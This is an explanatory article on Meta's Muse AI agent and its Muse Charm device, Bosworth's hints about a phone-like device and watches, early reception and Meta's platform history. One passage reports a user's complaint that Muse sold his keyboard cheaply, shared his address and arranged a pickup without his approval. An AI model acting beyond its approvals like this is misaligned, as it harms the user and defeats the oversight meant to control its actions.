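# Meta's interest in building a phone and watches around its Muse AI agent

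## What are Muse and the Muse Charm?

Muse is Meta's AI agent, and the Muse Charm is Meta's $299 pocket device for talking to it. The Charm reached US shops on 3 December 2026. In an interview Bloomberg published the same day, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that he would consider a phone-like device for Muse and that Muse gives Meta a reason to make a watch. Meta has announced neither product.

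Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced Muse on 8 September 2026 and showed the Charm about two weeks later. The Charm is one of several ways for users to reach the Muse agent they already have, and it has no agent of its own. A phone or watch would presumably be another way to reach Muse, so most of what matters about such devices depends on the agent.

### What an AI agent does

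An ordinary chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent can also carry out tasks in several steps using the user's own accounts and apps. For example, a chatbot can give advice about flights, but an agent can open a browser, fill in the airline's form and prepare a booking for the user to approve. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) briefly describes Meta's agent as a digital assistant that uses apps and websites autonomously on people's behalf.

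An earlier agent called OpenClaw was already popular with developers and programmers, but as the Oman Observer noted, agents had yet to catch on with anyone else, and Muse was one of the first that a major technology company had aimed at the mass market. Meta went further, calling Muse the "World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". The company says that Muse needs no technical skill and that talking to it is like messaging a person.

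### How Muse carries out a task

Muse runs in Meta's cloud rather than on the user's phone. It runs on a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. The machine has its own browser and stores the user's data and the logins for any services the user has connected.

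Users give Muse tasks by messaging it in a chat that looks much like a text thread, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it. They can give the agent a name, an avatar and a manner of speaking. A request can be small, such as sending an email, or open-ended, in which case Muse draws up a plan and then works through it. Muse works in the connected apps with the level of access the user has chosen for each. With email, for example, the user decides whether Muse may only read messages or also send them. When a task requires a website, Muse opens the browser on its virtual machine and fills in the forms there. Muse can also negotiate, and Meta's examples include selling a car for more money and lowering a bill.

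Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it sends a message when something changes or when it needs a decision. It asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. *Meta Muse Charm* (Park, 2026), a piece for the AI-assisted news site Skimwire, reports that Muse also asks before posting on social media. The user can open a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

A second agent, which Meta calls the Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user when it needs permission. Passwords and payment details are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them. Muse can also pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number, so the shop never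 receives the user's real card details.

That is how Meta says the approvals should work, but they may not always work that way in practice. In late September, NDTV reported a complaint from a user of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, who said Muse had sold his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace at a low price, given the buyer his address and arranged a late-night pickup, all without his approval. This is one person's account, but the whole arrangement depends on Muse getting the user's approval.

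Muse also stores what it learns about its user and uses those details unprompted. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for the user's dinner party, and accounts for the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. The user can tell it to forget particular things. An agent that acts on passing remarks becomes more useful as it hears more of them, which partly explains why Meta would want Muse within reach all day and not only when someone opens an app.

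Because the agent, the browser and the logins are all in Meta's data centre, the device in the user's hand only has to take in the request, play or show the reply, and pass on a yes or no. A very small device can do this, but it can do almost none of it without a connection, so the Charm's radios and data plan matter more than its processor.

### The model, the price and where Muse is available

Muse is the agent people use, and Muse Spark is the AI model that runs it, interpreting requests and deciding on the next step. When Meta announced the agent, it called Muse Spark its most capable model to date. Six days earlier, it had released an update, Muse Spark 1.3, that performed better in coding and agent work. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said at the time that the update would be a step toward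 personal agents.

Meta has since released two newer models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it also calls its most capable. NDTV reported that developers can get Muse Wonder through Meta's Model API (a service that lets other software call the model) and through a separate product, Muse Code, whose subscribers also get Wonder Full. Meta named Muse Spark as the agent's model at launch. The agent may well have moved to a newer model since then, because companies often change a product's model without renaming the product.

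Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need, and people who want it to do more can pay for a subscription. In the announcement, Meta did not give subscription prices or say where the free allowance ends. Beyond the price of the device and its data, the cost of owning a Charm therefore depends on how heavily its owner uses the agent.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September and in the UK in November 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reported that people could use the agent through an app for iOS and Android, the muse.ai website, or WhatsApp, where they can message it as they would a contact. Meta promised that a version for its AI glasses would follow soon. Muse also has a watch app, but Apple and Google limit what it can do. Meta sells the Charm only to adults in the United States.

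### The Muse Charm

Meta's product page introduces the Charm as the first device made for Muse. The owner presses a button and speaks a request, without having to unlock a phone or find an app. Muse then does the work in the cloud, as usual, and returns the result. The Charm has a touchscreen, but voice is the main way to use it.

Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) compared the Muse Charm in size to an Apple Watch, and Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, likened it to a Tamagotchi, the key-ring virtual pet of the 1990s. The Tamagotchi comparison fits the display, an OLED panel of roughly 2 inches. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026), the screen mainly shows the Muse mascot, a character whose name, look and voice the owner picks. A phone's screen, by contrast, is for reading, typing and running apps, and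 the larger device that Bloomberg asked Bosworth about would have much more room for these.

The button doubles as a fingerprint sensor, so the Charm can check who is pressing it. This seems sensible for a device that can spend its owner's money and is easy to lose. The Charm also has microphones, speakers and a camera on each side. Park, citing CNBC and The Verge, lists the front camera at 5 megapixels and the back camera at 9. Meta told CNBC that the cameras and microphone come on only when the user activates them. The casing's IP54 rating covers dust, light rain and spills, but not being dropped in water. Meta claims up to 24 hours of battery life, though heavy use could shorten that considerably.

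Meta's suggested uses for the Charm include taking notes in meetings, setting reminders, managing a calendar, watching for price drops and buying things. The agent already does or could do almost all of these from the phone app. The Charm adds single-press access and the option of leaving the phone at home. Meta also sells cases and straps that attach the Charm to a bag or keys, which TechSpot thought useful for a gadget small enough to lose.

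### Setting it up and getting it online

Meta's claim that the Charm needs a phone only for setup is broadly right. Setup requires an iPhone or Android phone and two apps signed in to the same Meta account, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s $299 Muse Charm can leave your phone behind after setup* (2026), which draws on Meta's help pages. In the Meta AI app, the owner pairs the Charm over Bluetooth, picks a Wi-Fi network and adjusts the device's settings. The Muse app handles the agent's preferences and connected services. Even after pairing, the Charm does not work until the owner finishes setup in the Muse app. Setup also requires Wi-Fi, even for owners who plan to use only mobile data afterwards.

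After that, the Charm connects over Wi-Fi where it can. If Wi-Fi isn't available, it uses its own 5G connection through the US mobile carrier Verizon. If neither is available, it can use the paired phone's connection over Bluetooth, as long as the phone is nearby and online.

The Charm's 5G connection carries only data. GeekRadar pointed out that the device cannot make ordinary phone calls, send text messages or reach the emergency services. Its owner can use it without a phone to ask Muse to book a table, for example, but anyone who needs to be reachable still has to carry a phone.

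### The launch and the data plan

Meta first showed the Charm on 23 September 2026 at its annual Meta Connect event, together with plans to bring Muse to its smart glasses, as Fried (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*. US orders opened on 1 December. At first, buyers could not order from Meta's website, which offered only to notify them later. They had to ask Muse, in its mobile app, to buy them a Charm, and then approve the order. This also demonstrated the agent's shopping, and it meant that the first customers all already used Muse. Shop sales began on 3 December, when Meta's launch post, *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), listed Muse and the company's own Meta Lab stores as the places to buy it.

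The $299 price includes 12 months of Verizon 5G. The year starts when the owner first activates the service, not on the day of purchase. Activation involves opening a carrier account in the Meta AI app and must happen by 31 December 2027, so a buyer who waited until the last day would have free data until the end of 2028. Hale (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299*, pointed out that the small print ties the free year to one device and one Meta account. Someone who sells a Charm halfway through the year cannot transfer the remaining months to a buyer with a different account. Meta can also slow the connection once the owner has used a certain amount of data in a month, but its published terms do not give the amount.

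After the free year, the owner has to pay for a plan to keep the 5G connection. Meta has not published a price for it, as GeekRadar, Hale and TechSpot all noted on 2 December. A customer who activated a Charm on the day it reached the shops will need to know the price by December 2027. Without a plan, the Charm can still go online over Wi-Fi or through the paired phone, which would suit someone who keeps it on a desk but not someone who bought it to go out without a phone.

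## What did Meta say about phones and watches?

In the interview with Mark Gurman on Bloomberg's *Power On* podcast, Andrew Bosworth talked about three kinds of hardware for Muse: a larger device with a screen, a watch, and devices for the home. Alan Dye also took part. He came to Meta from Apple and is chief design officer of Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's glasses, headsets and other devices. Neither Bosworth nor Dye announced a new product.

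### A larger device with a screen

The phone came up when Gurman asked whether Meta would ever make a bigger, rectangular device with a screen, like a smartphone. Bosworth answered, "I'd consider it" (Horne, 2026, *Meta says Muse could expand to watches and a phone-like device*, Android Authority).

The comparison with a smartphone may be Horne's own. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Won't Rule Out a Phone-Like Device for Muse*, describes the question as being about a bigger, rectangular device with a screen, and so does *Facebook手机”折戟13年后，Meta考虑开发手机形态Muse AI硬件* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Bosworth's answer was so short that its meaning depends entirely on the exact wording of the question.

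Bosworth's stated reason was that a bigger screen is good for watching media. According to IT之家, he gave Apple's iPhone Duo as an example.

Watching media is a slightly odd reason to make a Muse device, since Muse runs errands and people don't need an agent to watch a video. But Meta has a lot of video to show people on Instagram and Facebook, so a larger screen might help its existing business as much as Muse. A larger screen would also help with errands, such as reading a long email before Muse sends it or comparing several hotels, which would be hard on the Charm's 2-inch display. Horne and IT之家 mention only media, though, so the benefit for errands is an inference.

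Bosworth's answer commits Meta to very little. Faisal pointed out that the question was hypothetical. Executives often refuse to discuss unannounced products, so Bosworth's willingness to answer may mean that Meta does not mind people discussing the idea. But someone who had never thought about such a device could have given the same reply, so it does not show whether anyone at Meta is working on one.

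### Watches

On watches, Bosworth said that Meta had already built several versions but, in Horne's account, had struggled to give people a reason to buy one over those already on sale. A Chinese business news report, 界面's *Meta考虑开发类手机设备，以Muse AI助手为核心重构硬件产品布局* (2026), likewise gave a lack of differentiation as the reason Meta shelved them.

Bosworth thinks Muse changes this. In *Meta believes Muse AI is enough to warrant the return*, Diaz (2026) wrote for Android Central that Meta thinks the AI would make its watch "different enough".

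Horne suggested that the Muse app for Wear OS, Google's watch operating system, already gives an idea of how this might work. The app works alongside the phone app and lets users check on Muse's tasks and approve them from the wrist. Qureshi (2026), in *Meta Is Weighing an iPhone-Like Device and Reviving Its Smartwatch Plans*, added that a watch has a clearer purpose with an agent that can keep context between sessions and continue tasks in the background.

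This argument has some merit, because Muse often needs a quick yes or no while its user is busy, and glancing at a watch takes less effort than getting out a phone. But the Wear OS app weakens Bosworth's case, because people can already use it to approve Muse's tasks on a watch that Meta did not make. To set a Meta watch apart, Muse would have to do things on it that it cannot do on other companies' watches, or do the same things noticeably better. Apple's and Google's limits on Muse's watch app may leave Meta some room to do that.

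### Home devices

Bosworth also talked about dedicated Muse devices for the home. "A lot of us have loaded Muse onto our old Portals," he said, referring to the line of smart displays with cameras that Meta discontinued in 2022.

This is Bosworth's most concrete statement about Muse on other hardware, although it concerns products Meta no longer sells. An old Portal would be good enough because Muse needs little from the user's device. Meta can therefore test how Muse works in a kitchen or living room without designing a new device.

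Enthusiasm among Meta's own staff is weak evidence that other households would buy a new display. Horne reported no plan to make one, or to offer Muse to people who still own a Portal. But Faisal listed "a Portal-style smart display" among the devices in Meta's range, which goes further than the quotation.

### One agent, many devices

Bosworth calls the whole range a "constellation". "It's Muse at the center," he told Gurman, adding that people should use it however is convenient for them. Pero (2026) also quoted him in a Gizmodo piece, *More Meta Muse Hardware Could Be in the Pipeline*, as saying "It's not going to be one thing anymore because everyone's different". Glasses remain a big focus for Meta, but Bosworth said that some people would prefer something they can hold or wear on the wrist.

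A user would have the same Muse on every device. Someone could ask Muse to buy something through their glasses while walking, approve the purchase on a watch and read the details on a display at home. Muse's design already allows this because the agent runs in the cloud.

Qureshi and 界面 both contrasted this plan with Apple's, which puts the iPhone at the centre. In Bosworth's version, a phone-like device would be one option among several, rather than the flagship that a "Meta phone" is usually imagined to be, and people who did not want it could use Muse on another device. For now, Meta's devices still depend on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software, and even the Charm needs one for setup.

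Dye made a similar case from the design side. According to Faisal, he said, "We're not trying to create the singular icon." He wants a broad range of products, some of which may be right for one person and wrong for another. IT之家 reported that Dye thinks style, fashion and choice become extremely important once people are wearing a device.

Dye's argument works well for glasses and watches, which people choose partly for their looks, and for the Charm, which they can hang from a bag. It is weaker for a phone-like device, which would spend much of its time in a pocket. Hundreds of millions of people carry almost identical phones and seem content to express their taste through the case. Variety is also expensive because each device needs its own design, parts, testing and support, and Qureshi noted that Reality Labs has had heavy losses.

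Bosworth also plans to make Muse the theme of the coming year inside the company, and told Gurman that his memo to staff would be titled "2027: It's All About Muse". Hall (2026), in *Meta is open to building a smartphone, buoyed by Muse Charm success*, for the technology magazine T3, reported Bosworth as saying that Muse had given Meta greater focus. He presumably means that Meta's growing list of gadgets would all serve one agent. The memo's title doesn't name a device, so staff could spend all of 2027 on Muse by improving the agent and putting it on the glasses Meta already sells.

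### How firm each idea is

| Device | What Bosworth said | How firm it is | Date, price or specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger device with a screen | He would consider it, and a bigger screen is good for watching media | A willingness to consider the idea, in reply to a hypothetical question | None |
| Watch | Meta built several versions but struggled to give people a reason to buy one, and Muse changes that | An argument for a product that Meta has worked on before, with no announced decision to release it | None |
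| Home device | Muse has a place in the home, and many staff have put it on old Portals | Informal use by staff on discontinued hardware, with no announced product | None |

The watch is the best-supported idea, because Meta has already built versions of one and Bosworth has given a reason why the next might do better. The phone-like device is the least supported.

Levytam (2026), in *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans*, reported for the Apple news site iClarified that Meta was exploring larger handheld devices and watches "without committing to a 2027 launch". This looks right, since Faisal wrote that Meta had given no timeline for a phone, and neither Horne nor Qureshi gave a date for any of the new devices. Only Levytam specified 2027 when describing the lack of a launch date, so it is unclear whether Gurman asked about that year or Bosworth just gave no date.

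Faisal also mentioned a Meta smartwatch "reportedly pushed back to 2027". This is compatible with Bosworth declining to commit to 2027, because Meta could have an internal target for a watch that he did not want to confirm in public.

### How the headlines changed the story

Most headlines led with the phone, though Bosworth said more about watches, and some made a phone sound much more likely than he did.

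The change may have begun with Bloomberg. The link to its article contains the words "Meta considers phone-like device in hardware constellation built around Muse", which are probably close to the headline. Bosworth's "I'd consider it" is conditional, whereas "considers" suggests that Meta is already thinking about it. Gurman heard the whole conversation and may have had good reason to use the stronger wording, but the quoted answer alone doesn't justify it.

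Engadget stayed closest to what Bosworth said, with the headline *Meta won't rule out a phone-like device for Muse AI* (Shanklin, 2026). Android Authority was nearly as careful. Horne wrote in the headline that Muse "could" expand to "watches, home devices, and a phone-like device", and unusually put the phone last. In the summary below it, Horne described Bosworth as "open to building" such a device, which is slightly warmer than "I'd consider it" but still a fair paraphrase.

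Android Central went much further. Its headline was about "the return of its smartphone ambitions", and its description of the article said that Meta "wants to bring a Meta phone and smartwatch back to the table". This presented Bosworth's openness to the idea as a desire. The words "return" and "back" fit the watch fairly well, since Meta did shelve its watches. But they also misleadingly suggest that Meta is reviving an old phone project, when its last attempt was in 2013 and Bosworth was answering a question about a new device for Muse.

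T3 changed the description of the device. Hall's headline described Meta as "open to building a smartphone", but Hall opened the article more carefully with "a smartphone, or device with a larger screen". The headline also linked Meta's interest to the Charm's success, although the Charm had been in shops for only a day. In the summary, Hall wrote that demand for the Charm exceeded demand, presumably a mistake for supply.

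Smaller outlets made similar changes. Qureshi's headline said Meta was "weighing an iPhone-like device", while the article said Meta was "leaving the door open" to one. 界面 wrote that Meta was restarting hardware projects it had shelved, but then attributed to Bosworth only the remark that Muse had made those products attractive again. The second sentence of Kárník's (2026) Czech headline, *Meta zvažuje zařízení podobné telefonu. Bude celé postavené okolo AI*, means "It will be built entirely around AI", but the article said only that Muse *could* get a phone-like device of its own.

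Bosworth did not say that Meta was planning to sell a smartphone, but someone who read only the headlines from Android Central and T3 would reasonably conclude that it was. None of these writers invented the story, and most of their changes are small.

### Why a phone-like device need not be a smartphone

Gurman described the device he asked about by its size, shape and screen. People also expect a smartphone to make calls, send texts, reach the emergency services and run apps from many companies. A device can look like a phone without doing all of this. Apple's iPod touch, sold until 2022, looked much like an iPhone and ran many of the same apps, but it had no mobile connection and could not make ordinary phone calls.

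The Charm is already a smaller device of this kind, with a 5G connection but no ordinary calls or texts. Meta could make a phone-like device for Muse by giving the Charm a 5- or 6-inch screen and changing little else. This device would not need an app store, because Muse does not carry out its tasks on the device itself.

A true smartphone would be a far larger project. Meta would need an operating system that could run the banking, map and messaging apps people rely on, and it would need mobile carriers to provide full phone service. Bosworth neither mentioned nor ruled out any of this in the accounts by Horne, Faisal and IT之家.

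The one reason he gave, watching media, could apply to a device with or without other companies' apps. A device that showed only Instagram and Facebook videos would need nothing from other companies. If Meta wanted people to watch Netflix or YouTube too, the device would need those companies' apps or a good browser, and it would start to resemble a small tablet. If it couldn't handle calls and texts, its owners would still have to carry an ordinary phone, and Meta would have to persuade them that a second screen of about the same size was worth carrying.

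## How well has the Muse Charm been received?

People liked the Charm before anyone could buy it, but by 5 December 2026 there was almost no public evidence of how many had bought one, let alone whether they would keep using it. There is much better data on Muse itself, which has grown quickly, but it is weak evidence about the Charm because Muse is free and runs on phones people already own.

### What Meta could have known by 3 December

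T3's headline suggested that the Charm's "success" had encouraged Meta. This is hard to believe because Bosworth had seen at most two days of orders when the podcast interview came out, and he may have seen none if he and Gurman recorded it earlier. No ordinary customer had owned a Charm long enough to show whether people would keep using it.

Hall was more careful in the article itself, which cites a "positive reception" and doesn't mention sales. The early reception was positive. On 25 September, Diaz wrote in the headline of *Muse Charm is the AI Tamagotchi* (2026) that everyone seemed "to be in love with" the device. But Meta had only just shown it and had not yet released a price, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary published that week of a piece from the newsletter Platformer. Liking a picture of the device doesn't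 show that someone would buy it, and more than two months passed before anyone had to decide whether it was worth $299.

The published accounts of the interview, such as Qureshi's, also attribute Meta's renewed interest in other hardware to Muse rather than the Charm. Bosworth may have praised the Charm's launch elsewhere in the conversation, since he was there partly to promote it, but T3, not Bosworth, seems to have linked early sales to a possible phone.

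### Did demand exceed supply?

The only claim about demand for the Muse Charm is a line in Hall's summary that says demand exceeds demand. It also calls the device the "Meta Charm", so Hall or an editor probably wrote it in a hurry.

"Supply" is the obvious correction, but "expectations" would also fit, because Meta's executives do talk about exceeding expectations. In October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said of the shopping people did through Muse that "the volumes were above what any of us expected".

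The two corrections would mean different things. If demand exceeded supply, some people who wanted a Charm could not get one, perhaps only because Meta had made very few. If demand exceeded expectations, Meta had underestimated it and might still have plenty in stock. Either could be true with 5,000 orders or 500,000. Meta does not appear to have published how many Charms it has made or sold, or how long buyers have to wait, and without a number the claim is very weak evidence of how well the Charm has been received.

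Meta chose not to sell the Charm through the large chains, which could sell many of them before Christmas. That is consistent with a small first batch, but Meta may instead have wanted to show off Muse's ability to shop.

In November, The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business* reported that Meta hoped the Charm would boost its hardware business and draw people to Muse. Citing a person familiar with the plans, it said Meta would offer users subsidies.

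Everyone who placed the first orders was already using Muse, so those orders cannot show whether the Charm draws people to it. They are also a poor test of what people will pay, because the price includes a year of mobile data.

### How many people use Muse?

Muse's own growth is much better documented. The figures come from Meta's executives and from internal data that reporters have seen, and they count different things. The Platformer summary covers the first weeks. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* draws on internal data from around the start of October. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports what Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October.

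| Period | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, from 8 September | More than 500,000 | People using Muse | Platformer summary, citing The Information |
| Late September | "Millions" | People who had tried Muse | Platformer summary, quoting Zuckerberg |
| Around 1 October | More than 3 million | People giving Muse at least one prompt a week | The Information |
| Around 1 October | More than 4 million | People using Muse in any way at least once a week | The Information |
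| By 21 October | More than 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up a Muse agent | Osmonbekov |

The last figure is the largest partly because it includes everyone who set Muse up, even those who did so in September and never opened it again. Zuckerberg also said that a quarter of those people used it every day, which would be about 2.5 million. This number is more impressive because these people have made using Muse a habit.

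The total has some outside support. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the same call, pointed out that the total matched the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate of 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Downloads are not the same as accounts, and people can use Muse through WhatsApp or the website without downloading the app, but the two numbers are of similar size. In September, CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* also reported that the app was at the top of the App Store.

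According to Osmonbekov, Zuckerberg said of Muse's start that "this is more than twice the level that Threads started at". He cannot have meant the total number of users, because Threads reached 100 million in five days, as the Platformer summary pointed out, and Muse took six weeks to reach 10 million. He may have meant the share of people who come back every day, which Threads struggled with at first.

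People also trust Muse with money. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg told analysts that Plaid, which connects payment apps to bank accounts, had not seen such activity on any other service.

Muse's popularity is good news for the Charm because millions of people already want the agent it gives access to, but they may not want the device itself. Meta would sell about 100,000 Charms if one in a hundred of those 10 million people bought one, but only 10,000 if one in a thousand did, and Muse's figures don't show which is more likely. Muse's success may even make the Charm harder to sell, since the people who like the agent most already use it for free.

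### What have reviewers found?

Gurman reviewed the Charm for Bloomberg on 1 December, two days before his interview with Bosworth came out. He reportedly found that it handled shopping, email and scheduling, but needed a very good connection and did little more than Muse's free phone and watch apps. It also could not make phone calls.

Gurman's praise was mostly for Muse, which would presumably have done the same tasks just as well if he had asked from his phone. His complaints were mostly about the Charm itself.

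A poor connection limits the Charm more than it limits a phone, which can still take photos, play downloaded music and show saved maps without a signal. This matters most when the owner has left the phone at home, which is when the Charm is supposed to be most useful.

The overlap with the free apps is a more serious problem, and a Meta phone or watch would share it.

In *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, Siegler (2026), who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, argues that a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch could do everything the Charm does, and do it better. The Charm looks like an Apple Watch, which Siegler considers slimmer and more capable. This is a columnist's opinion, not a test result, and it leaves out the limits that Apple places on Muse's watch app.

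Siegler did like the Charm's reliance on voice and its own mobile connection. Siegler called the included year of data "actually quite a deal" and compared it to Amazon's first Kindle e-reader, which came with free mobile data so that it would work out of the box.

Amazon offers a free Kindle app, so a Kindle does little that a phone can't, but people still buy Kindles because the screen is much nicer for reading. A device can therefore sell even when a free app does the same job, as long as the device does it noticeably better. The Charm's main advantage would probably be speed, but its button saves only a few seconds, and it's unclear how many people will carry and charge a second device for that.

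Launch reviews can't show whether owners will still remember to carry the Muse Charm months later, because reviewers have a reason to use it every day until they finish their articles.

### The Humane Ai Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two start-ups tried to sell pocketable AI devices in 2024, and both attracted far more interest at launch than use afterwards.

Humane's Ai Pin was a square that clipped to the wearer's clothes, took spoken requests and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for a mobile connection and the AI service. The New York Times reported that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the year but had received only about 10,000 orders by April 2024. Reviewers found the Pin slow, hot and often wrong. That summer, according to The Verge, customers were returning more Pins than they were buying.

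In February 2025, HP bought most of Humane's assets and the Pins stopped working. *Muse Charm* (2026), a post by the software developer Michael Tsai, links to that news under the announcement of Meta's device.

The Rabbit R1 did better at first. It was a small orange box with a screen, a camera and a button for talking to it, and it cost $199 with no subscription. Rabbit sold its first 10,000 within a day of showing it in January 2024, and went on to sell about 100,000. The Verge reported that only about 5,000 people were using one daily by that September.

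The R1 also faced the objection that Gurman makes to the Charm. In 2024, Android Authority found that the R1's software was essentially an Android app and got it running on an ordinary phone, which led many people to ask why they needed the device. Rabbit replied that its service depended on much more than the app. In the Charm's case, Meta itself offers the app for free.

The Charm has some advantages over both devices. It costs less than half as much as the Pin, and its agent can already do useful things, whereas the AI models of 2024 often failed at the tasks the earlier devices were sold for. Humane also needed the Pin to succeed because it had little else to sell, while Meta could discontinue the Charm with little effect on most Muse users. Charm owners would be affected, because the device is useless without Meta's servers, just as the Pin is without Humane's.

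The Pin failed largely because it worked poorly, and the Charm may well avoid that problem. The R1 is the more worrying precedent, because plenty of people bought it and then stopped using it.

### What would be better evidence than early orders?

The first buyers of any gadget are unusual in that they like new things and have money to spare. The Charm's first buyers also already used Muse, and some were probably buying a Christmas present. Their orders show that the idea of the Charm appeals to enthusiasts, which was already fairly clear in September.

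A better measure is how many owners still use the Charm after about three months. If Meta sold 30,000 and half of the owners used theirs every day, the Charm would have 15,000 daily users. That is three times as many as the R1 had, even though the R1 sold more than three times as many units. A quarter of the people who set up Muse for free use it daily, which gives a rough benchmark. Charm owners are keener than that group and have paid $299, so a lower rate among them would be a bad sign.

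The number of Charms returned in January would also be informative, although Meta is unlikely to publish it. Another useful measure would be how many requests owners make through the Charm when their phone is within reach. Owners who choose it over a nearby phone find it more convenient, but if they use it only when the phone is elsewhere, its market is limited to people who like going out without one.

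The most useful figure for Meta might be how much people's total use of Muse changes after they buy a Charm. Meta gains almost nothing if an owner just moves ten requests a day from the phone to the Charm, even though the owner finds it a little more convenient.

Another test Qureshi named is whether people will pay for mobile data once the introductory offer ends. This is a good test because owners would be choosing to spend money on the Charm after the novelty has gone. The first free years end in December 2027, so Meta won't have the results if it decides on a phone or a watch before then.

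### Could a modest Charm still be a success?

Siegler doesn't think the Charm is a dud and says "it's more like a signal." On this view, the Charm's sales hardly matter because it is one of many devices that Meta intends to build around Muse. Siegler expects these to include a watch and eventually a "Muse Phone".

The idea is that agents like Muse could become something like a new operating system, in which people ask for things instead of opening apps. Such a system needs hardware, and Apple makes much of the hardware people now use. To change that, Meta would need a device that people control mainly by voice and that gets online without a phone, and the Charm lets it try both.

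Meta can afford the experiment, and even a hit would barely affect its total revenue. Selling 100,000 Charms would bring in about $30 million, while Meta's third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026, Associated Press).

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, Osmonbekov reported. Zuckerberg said that the company's existing apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user and that he expects Muse to earn more. If he is right, a Charm that led its owner to shop regularly through Muse could be worth more to Meta than its $299 price, even if Meta lost money on the device. But Muse is currently expensive to run, so heavy use also adds to Meta's costs.

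Meta could learn from a few tens of thousands of owners whether people are willing to talk to an agent on a train, which tasks they give it without a keyboard, and how often they want a larger screen to check something before approving it. If Charm owners kept picking up their phones to read what Muse had found, that would be a much better argument for a phone-like device than strong first-week sales.

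The Charm can test demand for Muse hardware only if some result would count as failure. It can't do that if strong sales are taken as evidence that people want the hardware and weak sales are excused as an experiment. Meta should worry if owners keep using Muse every day but stop carrying the Charm, because that would show they like the agent and are happy to use it on another company's phone.

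## Why has Meta wanted its own phone or watch, and why did earlier attempts fail?

Meta wants its own hardware mainly because almost all its users run its apps on devices with Apple's or Google's software. It has tried a phone, a home display, several watches and smart glasses. Only the glasses have sold well, and they still need a phone.

### Apple's and Google's rules

Faisal described Meta's apps as guests on Apple's and Google's platforms, subject to "their rules, fees and defaults". IT之家 wrote that Meta had spent years trying not to be a second-class citizen on those platforms.

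Zuckerberg made much the same point in a June 2015 email to colleagues, writing, "We are vulnerable on mobile to Google and Apple." In the email, which became public in 2019, he argued for heavy spending on virtual and augmented reality, which he hoped would be the next big platform after the phone.

In 2024, Meta began adding Apple's 30% commission to the bill when businesses paid through its iPhone apps to promote a post.

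In January 2019, Apple found that Facebook had been using a certificate meant for staff apps to distribute a market-research app to outsiders, some of them teenagers. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal apps stopped working on its employees' iPhones for about a day. Facebook had broken Apple's rules, but few companies of its size can have their internal software switched off by a competitor.

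### What App Tracking Transparency cost Meta

The rule that cost Meta the most came in April 2021, when Apple added App Tracking Transparency to the iPhone's software. Since then, companies have had to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt offers two choices, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".

Before the change, apps could read every iPhone's advertising identifier, a long code, unless the owner had turned it off. Suppose someone saw an advert for running shoes on Instagram and bought the shoes two days later in the shop's app. The app would send Facebook a record of the purchase along with the identifier, and Facebook would match the code to the person who had seen the advert. Facebook could then tell the shop that the advert had worked, and look for more people like the buyer.

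Without permission, apps cannot read the identifier, so the match often fails. A year after the change, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking, and fewer in the United States.

This made Facebook's adverts look worse than they were. In September 2021, the company told advertisers that it was undercounting website sales and other results from iPhone users by about 15%. A shop that spent $2,000 on adverts and made 100 such sales would have seen only 85 in Facebook's figures, so each sale would have seemed to cost about $23.50 instead of $20. The adverts also became less effective because Facebook knew less about who had bought what, so it was more likely to show adverts to the wrong people.

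In February 2022, David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated that Apple's changes would reduce Meta's revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta's shares fell 26% the next day, although investors were also worried about TikTok and a dip in Facebook users.

The $10 billion is Meta's own estimate, and the company had an interest in blaming Apple. The figure is at least plausible. Meta's revenue fell from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, its first annual decline. With another $10 billion, revenue would have grown by about 7%. But a strong dollar, a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also reduced revenue that year, and outsiders cannot separate these effects from Apple's.

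Meta has since fully recovered. Its revenue reached $134.9 billion in 2023, $164.5 billion in 2024 and about $201 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than half its total for 2022. Apple's rule does not limit what Meta learns from people's behaviour inside Facebook and Instagram, and Meta built AI models that use this information to predict which adverts will work. It also persuaded more advertisers to send it sales data directly from their servers.

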